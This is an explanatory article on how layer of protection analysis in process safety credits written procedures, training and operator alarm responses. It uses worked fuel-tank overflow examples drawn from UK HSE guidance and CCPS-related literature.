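# How much credit procedures and other administrative controls earn in process-safety risk assessment

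## How process-safety analysts count protection, and where written rules rank

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites such as refineries, chemical works and fuel depots. Major accidents are too rare at any one site for a company to judge its protection by counting them, so analysts estimate the risk. They take one way an accident could happen, work out how often its cause occurs, list the safeguards that could prevent the harm, and calculate how often the cause would occur and every safeguard would fail.

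Some items on such a list are engineered controls, which work without anyone choosing to comply, such as a valve that closes on its own when a tank is nearly full. Others are administrative controls, which work only by telling people what to do, such as a filling procedure, a training course, a permit to work, or a clause in a contract. Safety professionals have long preferred engineered controls, and their ranking, the hierarchy of controls, puts administrative controls near the bottom. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a common way of doing the calculation, reflects the same preference, and analysts using it seldom give a written rule a number of its own.

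### The hierarchy of controls

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guidance page from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists the familiar five levels in order of preference: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls, and personal protective equipment. In a workshop where people breathe solvent vapour, for example, the employer can stop using the solvent, switch to a water-based product, enclose the process and extract the vapour, rotate staff so that nobody spends long near it, or hand out respirators.

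The order follows from how much each option depends on people acting correctly every time. Once the solvent is gone, protection doesn't depend on anyone's actions. An extraction system needs a working fan and someone to maintain it. Rotation needs a supervisor who enforces the rota on every shift and workers who keep to it. A respirator protects only the worker who wears it properly every time. NIOSH gives the same reason for the order, stating that the upper three levels work "without significant human interaction", while the lower two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors.

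The ranking has no single inventor, and *Hierarchy of Controls*, a chapter in a 1985 Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, traces it through decades of American standards. A 1938 standard for protective equipment did not rank controls, but its commentary said that removing a hazard is better than shielding the worker from it. The commentary's example was granite cutting, where an exhaust system that draws off the dust is preferable to a mask. By 1947 an industrial hygiene textbook was calling respirators a last line of defence. The 1959 revision of the standard moved the idea from the commentary into the text, and a paragraph in a 1969 standard made engineering measures the primary means of control as far as feasible. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, copied that paragraph into its rules. For injuries, the National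 Safety Council's accident manual had its own four-step list: eliminate the hazard, guard it, train people to avoid it, and give them protective equipment.

Most of this history, and most of the arguments in it, concern respirators. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that engineered controls run continuously without supervision, protect everyone equally, and can be measured with instruments, but it was comparing them mainly with masks and earplugs and paid much less attention to procedures. The rank of administrative controls was less settled. OSHA's noise rule accepted administrative and engineering controls on equal terms, and by 1985 the agency usually gave safe work practices the same priority as engineering. The case for ranking written rules low therefore rests largely on their dependence on people, which they share with respirators. *Learning from high risk industries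 may not be straightforward*, a study of the hierarchy in healthcare, describes it as a ranking by presumed effectiveness, and how well the evidence supports that presumption is a separate question.

The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that hardware has weaknesses too. A ventilation system stops removing contaminants when its fan stops. Employers who replaced petroleum naphtha with carbon tetrachloride later learned that the substitute was toxic.

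Chemical engineers use different labels for much the same order. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, sorts risk management into inherent, passive, active and procedural strategies, a scheme he takes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body. He says this order, from most to least reliable, holds "usually (but not always)". The inherent strategy, which Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI first set out in 1978, removes the hazard or shrinks it until the consequences are tolerable. For example, one company built a new plant beside its supplier of ethylene oxide and piped the chemical in, which eliminated a large storage tank. A passive device, such as a wall around a tank, works just by being there. An active device has to sense a problem and respond. For example, a high-level switch detects that a tank is about to overfill, shuts the feed valve and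 stops the pump. Procedural measures are operating procedures, training, checklists and other arrangements that depend on people.

California's refinery safety regulation, the Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries*, ranks controls from most to least effective and puts procedural protection layers last. These include policies, training, administrative checks and emergency response. The regulation also requires refineries to assess the safeguards in every major-accident scenario by LOPA or an equally effective method. A designer can use the ranking to choose between two controls, but needs numbers to decide whether all the controls together are enough.

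### Layer of protection analysis, step by step

According to Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, the CCPS and several companies, including Dow, developed LOPA in the 1990s. Some companies wanted a quick way to pick out the scenarios that deserved a full quantitative study, while others wanted to know how reliable an automatic shutdown had to be. The method became more widely used in Britain after December 2005, when a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed and the vapour cloud exploded. Regulators and industry then recommended LOPA for fuel depots and explained how to apply it in the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). This remains a good guide to the method because an overflowing tank is a simple accident.

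In its basic form LOPA works in powers of ten. Analysts accept the roughness and compensate with cautious assumptions.

The analysis starts with a scenario, which pairs a cause with a consequence. For example, someone sends petrol to a tank that is already full, the tank overflows, the vapour ignites and a person dies. Scenarios usually come from an earlier study in which a team goes through the plant asking what could deviate from normal. The Health and Safety Executive wants the LOPA team to include people who know how the job is really done, which may differ from what the designer or site managers intended.

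Next the analyst estimates the frequency of the initiating event, the failure or error that starts the scenario. This is the yearly failure rate for equipment, and for human error it is the number of times a year someone does the task multiplied by the human error probability (HEP), the chance of getting the task wrong on one occasion. In Chambers's example, an operator opens the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 attempts. With 50 fillings a year, the error happens 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 times a year, or once every four years.

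Some causes matter only under certain conditions. A stuck level gauge can make a tank overflow only while the tank is filling. If each of the 50 fillings takes 24 hours, the tank is filling for 1,200 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the analyst multiplies the gauge's failure rate by 0.137. This factor is an enabling condition. The factor does not apply to the valve error, because the count of 50 fillings already accounts for the time at risk.

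The analyst then considers the protection layers, each of which has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. A layer with a PFD of 0.1 fails once in ten demands, so it cuts the accident frequency tenfold. The analyst counts this reduction as the layer's credit.

Even when every layer has failed, harm may not follow, because the vapour may disperse without igniting or nobody may be nearby. Analysts call the probabilities of such circumstances conditional modifiers. The Health and Safety Executive declined to publish standard values for them because analysts had a record of copying numbers from the literature without the caveats.

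For each cause, the analyst multiplies all these figures together, and then adds up the results for all the causes of the same accident:

Accident frequency = sum over all causes of (initiating frequency × enabling probabilities × PFDs of the layers × conditional modifiers)

In the last step, the analyst compares the total with a target. On the Health and Safety Executive's risk matrix, a scenario that kills one person is broadly acceptable if its frequency is below 0.00001 a year. Between that and 0.0001 a year, it is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. A scenario that kills between 11 and 50 people is broadly acceptable only below 0.0000001 a year. If the total exceeds the target, the gap determines how reliable any additional layer of protection must be.

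Chambers works through a Buncefield-type overflow with five causes. His figures are typical of those in the studies companies sent to the regulator, though he does not endorse them for use elsewhere.

| Cause | Frequency a year | Enabling probability | PFD of alarm with operator response | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 | 0.137 | 1 (no credit) | 0.0000033 |
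| Operator lines up the wrong tank | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0000060 |
| Operator miscalculates the free space | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0000060 |
| Ship sends too much fuel | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0000060 |
| Tank inlet valve fails open | 0.02 | 0.137 | 1 (no credit) | 0.0000007 |
| Total | | | | 0.0000219 |

Every row also includes a factor of 0.1 for a level check by a second operator, 0.1 for an automatic trip, 0.8 for ignition and 0.03 for the calm weather that such a cloud needs. The total is about 220 times the target of 0.0000001 a year, which is set that low because the explosion could kill members of the public. Closing the gap requires another automatic safety function with a PFD of about 0.0046. Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers PFDs between 0.1 and 0.01, and SIL 2 covers those between 0.01 and 0.001, so this function has to reach SIL 2. If the analyst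 had assessed each cause separately, none would have required more than SIL 1, which is why Chambers insists on adding them up.

In this example, the three human errors make up about four-fifths of the total, and people also provide two of the three layers of protection.

### What counts as a layer

An analyst may credit a safeguard as an independent protection layer (IPL) only if it can stop the scenario by itself, does not depend on the initiating event or on any other layer, and can be audited.

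To stop the scenario by itself, a safeguard must be able to detect the danger, work out what to do, and do it in time. Chambers (2016), who helped to write the 2009 guidance, calls this test "detect – think – do" in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. A high-level alarm with its own sensor covers only the detecting. Somebody still has to decide what the alarm means and then close a valve or stop a pump. The Health and Safety Executive treats an incomplete safeguard as an improvement to some other layer, so the alarm may make that layer more reliable but gets no separate factor in the multiplication. The smell of petrol is also incomplete as a safeguard, because it may warn an experienced worker that something is wrong but is unlikely to show where the leak is.

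A written procedure fails this test on its own because it cannot detect a problem or close a valve. An analyst can instead credit a person who has an instrument to read, enough time to act, and a working means of stopping the flow. The procedure helps that person perform, and regulators allow credit for the response only under detailed conditions.

Two layers with PFDs of 0.1 have a combined PFD of 0.01 only if they fail independently. Suppose both take their reading from one level sensor, and that sensor accounts for nearly all their failures. When one layer fails, the other almost always fails too, so the combined PFD stays close to 0.1, and an analyst who multiplied the two would overstate the protection about tenfold. In Chambers's table, the alarm takes its signal from the gauge, so it correctly gets no credit when the gauge is what failed.

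Protection layers can share a person just as they can share a sensor. In the 2016 slides, Chambers says that for any claim of credit for an operator, the regulator asks whether the operator relies on the control system's own sensor, stops the process with equipment that belongs to another layer, or has other duties that compete for attention. If any answer is yes, the layer is not independent and the regulator would refuse the credit.

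Chambers's later example, in the 2020 paper, seems to conflict with that rule. The second operator stops an overfill by setting off the high-level trip, which also counts as a separate layer. If the trip's valve jams, both layers fail. A strict reviewer would remove the second operator's factor of 0.1, and the total would rise tenfold. The Health and Safety Executive permits a looser standard of "sufficient" independence, but the analyst then has to examine how each element can fail, typically with fault trees and a formal study of human reliability.

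The Health and Safety Executive uses "audit" to mean continuing proof that the layer still performs as the analyst assumed. The company has to know how the layer could deteriorate, what to check and how often, and how to confirm that the checks take place. A level sensor needs routine inspection and testing. For people, the regulator looks for training records, up-to-date documents, emergency exercises and observed practice, along with some equivalent of the functional test that engineers run on hardware. A technician can raise the float on a level switch and watch the valve close, but there is no equally simple test for an administrative measure, such as whether a night shift still follows step six of a procedure. Chambers describes this as an unsolved problem, since an analyst may estimate an operator's reliability at the start and have no good way of establishing that it has lasted.

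### The limit on the basic process control system

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, applies a further restriction to the equipment and people that run the plant from day to day. It separates the safety systems from the basic process control system, which keeps levels, flows and temperatures where they should be.

When a failure of the control system is the initiating event, analysts may not assume fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year (one failure in eleven years). When they count the control system as a protection layer, they may claim a risk reduction of at most ten, which means a PFD no lower than 0.1. (The 2016 slides give the limit as less than ten.) A site whose control system has performed better than this for years must still use these limits, unless it designs and operates the whole system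 to IEC 61511. The Health and Safety Executive explains that companies may make small changes to the hardware and software of ordinary control equipment without the scrutiny that a safety system would get.

In the UK guidance, the basic process control system includes people. The standard's definitions do not always make this explicit, so the Health and Safety Executive specified that the system includes the operators who control the tank level, the communications between them, the alarms that reach them through the control system, and their response to those alarms. Routine operator action is therefore subject to the same limit on claimed risk reduction as the control computer. However good the filling procedure is, an analyst cannot claim that the normal running of the tank, operators included, reduces risk a hundredfold.

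When the control system caused the initiating event, the cautious approach is to give no credit to any other part of that system. The Health and Safety Executive also accepts a single layer within it, with credit for a factor of ten at most, if the analyst can show that the layer is separate enough from the cause. If an automatic gauge fails, the operator who was filling the tank may still count as the person who responds to an independent high-level alarm. If the initiating event is that operator's own failure to stop the transfer, the operator's response to a later alarm may not count. Some operators set reminder alarms for themselves near the end of filling. These alarms depend on the same operator, so they can support a lower error probability but cannot count as a protection layer.

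An automatic shut-off that complies with IEC 61511 earns the probability of failure on demand that matches its safety integrity level. One that does not comply can be credited with at most a tenfold risk reduction, the same as an operator answering an alarm through the control system. The limit reflects how rigorously a company designs, tests and manages the safeguard, and companies seldom apply that rigor to routine human action.

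### A fuel tank as a worked example

At a hypothetical depot, a fuel tank receives 100 transfers a year. The operator starts one in every 100 without enough space in the tank, so the initiating frequency is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year. Two layers protect against an overflow: an alarm with operator response, which has a PFD of 0.1, and an automatic shut-off, which has a PFD of 0.01. The chance that the vapour ignites and someone is close enough to be killed is 0.1.

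1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year

The depot can expect a fatal accident of this kind once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year. That equals its target, so it just passes. On the Health and Safety Executive's matrix, this frequency is at the upper edge of the tolerable band, and the company would still have to show that it could not reasonably reduce the risk further.

The credit for the alarm and the shut-off is conditional. The person who answers the alarm cannot be the operator who started the transfer, and the alarm cannot depend on anything the first mistake has already disabled. The shut-off needs its own sensor and valve, and it must comply with IEC 61511 because its PFD is better than 0.1. If either safeguard fails to meet its conditions, the result is at least ten times worse. It is 0.001 a year if the alarm earns no credit, and the same if the shut-off only earns a PFD of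 0.1. The calculation also covers only one cause. A real study would add others, such as stuck gauges and misrouted deliveries, and this depot has no margin for them.

Suppose the depot now issues a written rule that operators must measure the free space in the tank before every transfer. An analyst who counts the rule as another layer with a PFD of 0.1 lowers the estimated frequency to 0.00001 a year, a tenth of the target. But if the error rate of one in 100 already applies to operators who work under such a rule, the frequency is still 0.0001 a year.

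## Deciding where a procedure belongs in the calculation

The depot's rule about measuring free space covers what an operator does before a transfer starts. Other procedures cover how a technician puts a shut-off back into service after a test, or how an operator responds to an alarm. Each affects a different term in the calculation. To find the right term, the analyst can ask what would go wrong if people ignored the procedure.

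| Where the procedure belongs | Test question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event frequency | If people ignore it, does the scenario start more often? | Measure the free space before a transfer |
| PFD of equipment | If people ignore it, is a safeguard more likely to be out of action when the plant needs it? | Take the shut-off out of bypass after a test |
| Enabling condition | Does it bring a hidden fault to light before the process enters a dangerous phase? | Confirm that cooling works before starting a reaction |
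| Independent protection layer | Does it direct someone to stop the scenario after it has started? | Close the inlet valve when the high-level alarm sounds |
| Nowhere | Do the other figures already assume it, or would none of them change without it? | A general safety training course |

A procedure can belong in different parts of the calculation for different causes of the same accident, but the analyst should count each of its effects only once.

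### Procedures that prevent the initiating event

A protection layer acts after the initiating event. Teaching slides from Purdue University give this rule and exclude training as a layer. In *Are Your Credits Worthy?*, Lay, Long and colleagues (2012), all four of whom worked at OSHA, agree. They argue that normal operating procedures and training keep a process within its normal range, whereas a safeguard acts once the process has left it, so a hazard study should never list normal procedures or training as safeguards. They accept emergency procedures if the team verifies that the written procedure matches actual practice, that operators are trained and able to carry it out, and that someone keeps it up to date.

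A filling procedure therefore belongs in the initiating event frequency. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) also puts procedures, training, checklists and drills there, as ways to make human error less frequent. Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the first LOPA textbook (CCPS, 2001).

The main argument against crediting the procedure separately is that the error rate already includes it. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, list what a site needs before it can claim a low rate of about 0.01 errors per task. The step must appear in a clear, accurate written procedure that marks it as critical. Workers must have a checklist that the site enforces, initial training that stresses the step, and regular practice. They expect three to five times as many errors without the checklist, and they assume that people will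 always get the step wrong if the procedure omits it.

An analyst who enters 0.01 for the depot's operators has therefore already assumed a sound procedure and trained staff. Adding "procedure and training" as a layer with a PFD of 0.1 counts them twice and lowers the estimate tenfold, although nothing at the depot has changed.

The extra layer would also fail the independence test, because an operator who starts a transfer without enough space has probably skipped the measurement too. Bridges and Clark treat skipping several steps that check the same thing as no less likely than skipping one, because the worker sees the shortcut as another way of doing the job.

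Sometimes a procedure changes how people work, and the analyst can then lower the error rate. Bridges and Clark reproduce figures from a US nuclear industry handbook, which gives an error probability of 0.05 per step when workers have a written procedure but don't use it, and 0.01 when they follow a long procedure without tick boxes. Suppose the depot's operators used to ignore their procedure and supervisors have now got them to follow it. The initiating frequency falls from 100 × 0.05 = 5 a year to 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year. Because the other terms stay the same, the accident frequency also falls by a factor of five, from 0.0005 to 0.0001 a year.

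Rounding can hide a smaller improvement. Bridges and Clark would round an error probability of 0.003 up to 0.01 in a basic LOPA, so a site that introduced checklists and cut the probability from 0.01 to 0.003 would see no change in its result. A manager could wrongly conclude that the checklists were worthless.

The opposite mistake is to neglect a procedure because it has no line of its own in the calculation. If the depot's error rate drifted from 0.01 to 0.1, the accident frequency would rise tenfold, just as it would if the alarm stopped working. Bridges and colleagues complain that some companies look after their protection layers as critical features but take less care of whatever keeps the initiating event rare.

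Bridges and Clark say that some organisations claim a PFD of 0.1 for an alarm response simply because they have a procedure and a training programme. They argue that a site must validate a human response just as it must validate equipment, preferably through drills or tests.

### Errors that leave equipment disabled

Operators notice some errors right away. If an operator forgets to open a feed valve, nothing flows, and the operator goes back and opens it. Other errors are unrevealed, meaning that no one notices them until someone tests the equipment or the plant needs it. For example, a worker may leave a valve closed downstream of a control valve that is not yet in use.

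Testing can cause unrevealed errors, because technicians often have to bypass or isolate a safety function to test it. Suppose the depot's technicians test the automatic shut-off once a year, and after one test in 100 they leave it disabled. Nobody notices until the next test. On any given day, the shut-off has a 0.01 chance of being disabled, in which case it is certain to fail, and a 0.99 chance of being in service with its usual PFD of 0.01.

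0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, or about 0.02

The accident frequency becomes 1 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year, which is double the depot's target. The procedure for returning the shut-off to service belongs in this PFD. If technicians followed it perfectly, the PFD would return to 0.01 but go no lower, because the procedure cannot make the shut-off more reliable than its hardware.

More frequent testing only partly solves the problem. The hardware's share of the PFD is roughly proportional to the time between tests, so testing twice a year would cut it from 0.01 to about 0.005. But each test still has a one in 100 chance of leaving the shut-off disabled, so the total falls only to about 0.015. Finding the error quickly works much better. If an alarm leads someone to restore the shut-off within a day, the share from human error drops from 0.01 to about 0.00003.

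*SIL-3, SIL-2, and Unicorns* (Dowell, Massello and colleagues, 2019) recommends an alarm that repeats while a safety function is in bypass, but warns that staff may acknowledge it and deliberately leave the bypass in place. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) calls for a cross-check of the valves that isolate a relief valve as soon as anyone has moved them. If a valve left in the wrong position were found only at an audit weeks later, the vessel would be unprotected until then.

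One in 100 is a plausible figure for such errors. Dowell and colleagues cite data from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, where staff failed to restore equipment after maintenance about once in 200 times. They regard that site as having excellent control of human error, and use 0.02 per step as typical of the plants their consultancy visits. In one of their examples, a shutdown function has a hardware PFD of 0.008, which is good enough for SIL 2. They then add the human errors:

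- 0.0077 for leaving the valves to all three sensors closed
- 0.0077 for miscalibrating all three sensors
- 0.02 for leaving the whole function in bypass
- 0.02 for leaving a relay in bypass

The total is about 0.063, which is only SIL 1. The usual calculation for verifying a SIL leaves these terms out, and *Human Error Limits Sil Rating* (2024) was still criticising the omission five years later. Dowell and colleagues acknowledge more industry data is needed to confirm that testing and bypass errors dominate, so the 0.063 is better read as an illustration than a measurement.

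The evidence on relief valves is more direct. These valves open to stop a vessel bursting, and many have isolation valves beside them that workers close for maintenance. Sites commonly rely on a seal and a tag to keep the isolation valves open. Bridges and colleagues report that studies at several companies found the isolation valves wrongly closed 1 to 4 per cent of the time, even with the tag in place. The relief valves' own PFDs were between 0.001 and 0.02. The committee writing the CCPS's guidelines therefore set the PFD for the whole arrangement at 0.1. A site can claim a lower PFD once independent audits show an error rate below 0.005, or it installs something more reliable than a tag, such as a key system that prevents start-up while the relief path is blocked.

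All these calculations depend on the test finding the fault. Lay and colleagues describe a site that unloaded chlorine from railcars, where operators tested the emergency shut-off valves every day by pressing the button but never checked that the valves closed. Corrosion had built up inside the valves, and when a hose failed, they did not close and a large amount of chlorine escaped beyond the site.

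### Time at risk and other enabling conditions

The CCPS separates enabling conditions from conditional modifiers by their place in the scenario. Enabling conditions concern the events leading up to a release, and conditional modifiers generally concern what happens afterwards, according to a summary of the CCPS guidelines from its parent organization, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). An enabling condition is neither a failure nor a protection layer.

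The probability of an enabling condition has to be independent of the initiating event. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston with electric heating to stop it freezing. If the power fails once a year and freezing weather lasts one week in 52, the pipe freezes about 0.02 times a year. But if the cold weather causes the power failures, the two always coincide, so the factor of 0.02 no longer applies and the pipe freezes once a year.

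The most common enabling condition is time at risk, the fraction of the year in which a failure could lead to the accident. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the example of a chemical reaction run in eight-hour batches, where losing the cooling water causes a runaway only during a critical two-hour stage. If the plant makes 400 batches a year, that stage takes up 800 of the year's 8,760 hours, a fraction of 0.091. If the cooling fails once in ten years, an analyst might then estimate 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.0091 runaways a year.

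This is correct only if someone always notices when the cooling fails outside the critical stage. If a blocked line goes unnoticed, the next batch enters its critical stage without cooling. If every failure goes unnoticed, each one eventually causes a runaway, and the runaway frequency is 0.1 a year, 11 times the estimate. The test in *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* is whether staff will detect a failure outside the critical stage before the next critical stage begins.

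A procedure can make the answer yes. It can forbid operators to start the critical stage until they have confirmed the flow and temperature of the cooling water. Some plants go further and run a dummy batch first to test the controls and utilities. The check justifies the factor of 0.091, so the analyst cannot also count it as a layer. It will sometimes fail too. If operators miss a cooling failure at one check in 100, the runaway frequency is:

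0.1 × (0.091 + 0.909 × 0.01) = 0.010 a year

That is close to the original estimate. If they miss one in ten, the frequency is 0.018, about twice the estimate.

The same question casts doubt on a figure in Chambers's table of overflow causes. He multiplied the failure rate of the level gauge by 0.137, the fraction of the year that the tank is filling. But a gauge can stick while the tank is idle, when a steady reading looks normal, and still be stuck when the next transfer starts. Unless the fault is found before then, the factor should be 1. The gauge's contribution then rises from 0.0000033 to 0.000024 explosions a year, and the total nearly doubles.

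At the hypothetical depot, the free-space rule could help when the cause is a stuck gauge. Operators will discover the fault before the transfer begins if they measure the level by lowering a tape into the tank, but not if they read the gauge. The rule is part of the error rate for the operator's own mistake, and it supports an enabling condition for the stuck gauge.

### Conditional modifiers

Administrative controls can also affect conditional modifiers, such as the chances of ignition and of someone being nearby. A permit system limits welding near flammable materials, for example, and an exclusion rule keeps people away during start-up. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* warns that some companies already allow for these chances when they choose a severity category, in which case a separate factor would count them twice.

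Such rules are hard to rely on. Bridges and colleagues mention a hot work permit that was sound when issued, because no flammable material was present, but conditions in the plant then changed and a release reached the welding sparks. They also set the probability of someone being present at 1 whenever a human error starts the scenario, since the person who made the error is often in the danger zone.

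Bridges and Dowell advised the CCPS against publishing guidelines on these factors. They would leave both kinds out of LOPA in most cases, because companies seldom validate them or track changes that affect them. When their firm reviewed about 200 scenarios for one client, it found the client had misapplied time at risk essentially every time. Primatech, another consultancy, warns against adding such a factor, or reducing one tenfold, just to reach a tolerable result.

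AIChE replies that leaving the factors out can also mislead. If an analyst treats every release as certain to ignite, the company may spend money on the wrong risks. Bridges and Dowell would compensate by relaxing the target to 0.001 a year for an accident that kills one person. That is ten times the upper limit of the tolerable band on the Health and Safety Executive's matrix, so a British depot could not simply adopt it.

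A company that keeps a time-at-risk factor should therefore support it with the kind of evidence a protection layer would need. For the batch reaction, that means records showing that operators confirmed that the cooling was working before each critical stage, and periodic trials to test whether they notice a cooling failure.

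## Testing whether an operator's action counts as a protection layer

An operator's response to a particular alarm or reading can count as an independent protection layer, unlike the free-space rule, which operators follow before every transfer. The analyst credits the whole arrangement that makes the response work, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides into a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, an operator, and the valve or pump that the operator uses. The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan what to do and do it.

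An operator is sometimes a better choice than an automatic shutdown. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) point out in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* that an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Needless shutdowns cost money, and accidents can happen during the restart. But an operator's response earns credit only if it passes several tests.

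### A separate signal and a separate person

Neither the signal to the operator nor the equipment the operator uses must depend on something that has already failed, such as a stuck gauge. If the accident began because the inlet valve would not close, a response that relies on closing that valve will not work.

Bridges and colleagues reproduce part of a hazard study of a row of storage spheres. Operators draw liquid from one sphere and switch to another when the level runs low. If they switch too late, the equipment downstream loses its feed. The study gives no credit for the low-level alarm on the ordinary level indicator, because operators use that indicator to decide when to switch. It gives provisional credit for a second alarm, which has its own transmitter and leaves operators more than 60 minutes to act.

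The person who responds must also not be the person who made the mistake. Whatever caused the first error, perhaps fatigue, illness, distraction or a faulty instruction, will probably still be present when the alarm sounds. Bridges and colleagues go further and count any work group, such as an operating shift, only once in a scenario. Bridges and Clark include supervisors in the group because people who work together soon come to trust each other. They also usually treat maintenance and operations staff as one group. To count as separate, a second group must share no staff with the first and have an incentive to find the first group's mistakes. Near-miss reports and audits must also show that it acts independently.

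Bridges and Clark allow an exception when the second action is far enough from the first, or late enough after it, or when a missed alarm keeps repeating while there is still time to act. The second alarm on the spheres seems to need this exception. If the operators were late because they weren't paying attention, the same shift will have to respond to the second alarm.

The Health and Safety Executive makes a different exception by letting an analyst credit the person who made the error with some chance of noticing it and recovering, but only if a specialist in human reliability supports the estimate.

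### Instructions, time and strength

An ordinary step-by-step procedure often doesn't work well for responding to an alarm, because nobody can predict what state the plant will be in when the alarm sounds. Bridges and colleagues recommend a troubleshooting guide that covers what to do immediately, how to tell whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to work around the problem. Many companies build these guides into the control system so that an operator can open the right one with one click. The Health and Safety Executive advises caution about giving the operator's response any credit if the operator may have to ask a supervisor what to do.

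The operator also needs enough time to respond. Bridges and colleagues define the maximum allowable response time as the period from when the level, pressure or other reading reaches the alarm point until it is too late to prevent the accident. They usually want it to be no more than half the process safety time, their term for the total time available. The maximum allowable response time should be more than 10 minutes if someone has to investigate in the plant, and more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room.

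The analyst then checks that the response fits:

Detection time + decision time + action time ≤ maximum allowable response time

Detection is quick when an alarm sounds in a staffed control room. If operators would discover the problem only on a round they make every four hours, the analyst has to allow at least four hours. Bridges and colleagues allow five minutes for the decision in a simple process and 10 minutes in a complex one, provided the operator has a troubleshooting guide. They give no LOPA credit if the operator would have to diagnose a new kind of fault. The 10 minutes comes from research on nuclear control rooms, which suggested that operators have a 90 per cent chance of diagnosing a fault correctly if they have at least 10 minutes, and a 99 per cent chance if they have 40.

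Suppose an operator takes one minute to notice an alarm, five to decide what to do, and six to reach a valve and close it. The total of 12 minutes is within a 15-minute limit but not a 10-minute one. The Health and Safety Executive wants these estimates to allow for less experienced operators and for experienced ones who have never seen this alarm.

A depot can give operators more time to respond by setting the alarm lower. In one of the Health and Safety Executive's examples, a company timed its emergency exercises and decided to allow 10 minutes to stop a transfer. The level in the tank rises by 2.43 metres an hour, so the company set the alarm 0.4 metres below the overfill level. Allowing 15 minutes would put the alarm about 0.6 metres below. At a filling rate of 1,100 cubic metres an hour, the extra five minutes would reduce the usable storage by about 92 cubic metres.

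Finally, the operator must be physically able to do the job and get clear before the danger arrives. Bridges and Clark say some manual valves take several operators more than an hour to close, even with a valve wrench. Someone therefore has to try the valve in the field.

### Four screening questions

Bridges and colleagues use four questions to decide whether expert judgment is enough to support the usual PFD of 0.1:

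- Does the operator have less than 15 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and act?
- Does the operator have to respond without explicit criteria and instructions?
- Does a critical or emergency response involve more than one person?
- Does the operator get no feedback on whether the action is working?

If every answer is no, the analyst can use 0.1 without further calculation. If any answer is yes, the site has to support the figure with drills or a calculation that adjusts a basic error rate for conditions such as fatigue and poor procedures. If the calculated PFD is above 0.1, the action earns no credit.

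The company that allowed 10 minutes to stop a transfer would fail the first question. The operator's action might still qualify because the company had timed real exercises, but the company could not rely on judgment alone.

### Drills, records and audits

Everyone who might have to answer the alarm needs training, including people who cover for illness and holidays. Bridges and Clark suggest that each operator then practise the response about once a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already requires annual tests of nuclear plant operators on abnormal procedures. Bridges and colleagues find that most of the chemical companies they deal with test their instruments but have no programme to test how people respond to critical alarms.

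Bridges and colleagues describe trials of short drills at three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer gave a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Each drill took less than 15 minutes, including the paperwork. The companies ran 98 drills covering 12 different responses, and the operators passed all of them. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

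These results are encouraging, but the card told the operator about the alarm, so the tests did not measure whether anyone would have noticed it. People are also under more stress in a real event, so Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the failure rate seen in drills.

Four of the responses had only five tests each. Five passes are weak evidence, since an operator who fails one time in three would still pass five in a row about 13 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1, a site needs 29 tests without a failure, or 59 if it doubles the measured rate to allow for stress. Together, the 98 tests are enough, but only if the 12 responses are similar enough to combine. The companies thought they were, and suggested testing a sample of 5 to 10 per cent of the combinations of operator and task.

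The site should keep the results and audit the whole arrangement. Bridges and colleagues typically recommend a first audit after one year and another every five years after that. An auditor can check whether operators on every shift took part in the drills and finished in time, and whether the troubleshooting guide still matches the plant.

### Why a PFD of 0.05 becomes 0.1

Bridges and Clark estimate that a person working under the best conditions fails to respond correctly about 1 time in 20, a PFD of 0.05, but they round this up to 0.1.

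One reason for caution is that the layer includes equipment. Suppose the sensor and alarm fail on 2 per cent of demands, the valve fails on another 2 per cent, and the operator fails on 5 per cent. The PFD of the whole layer is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.088

The estimate is also too rough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.1. In their review of 30 years of LOPA, Bridges and colleagues say that the figures in a calculation are usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. At the hypothetical depot, changing the alarm's PFD from 0.1 to 0.05 would halve the calculated accident frequency to 0.00005 a year, and the depot would appear to have a comfortable margin although nobody had improved anything. The analyst also can't count on errors in different figures cancelling out, because the same managers oversee the training, testing and maintenance behind all the layers. If they do this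 badly, every layer is likely to be worse than the analyst assumed.

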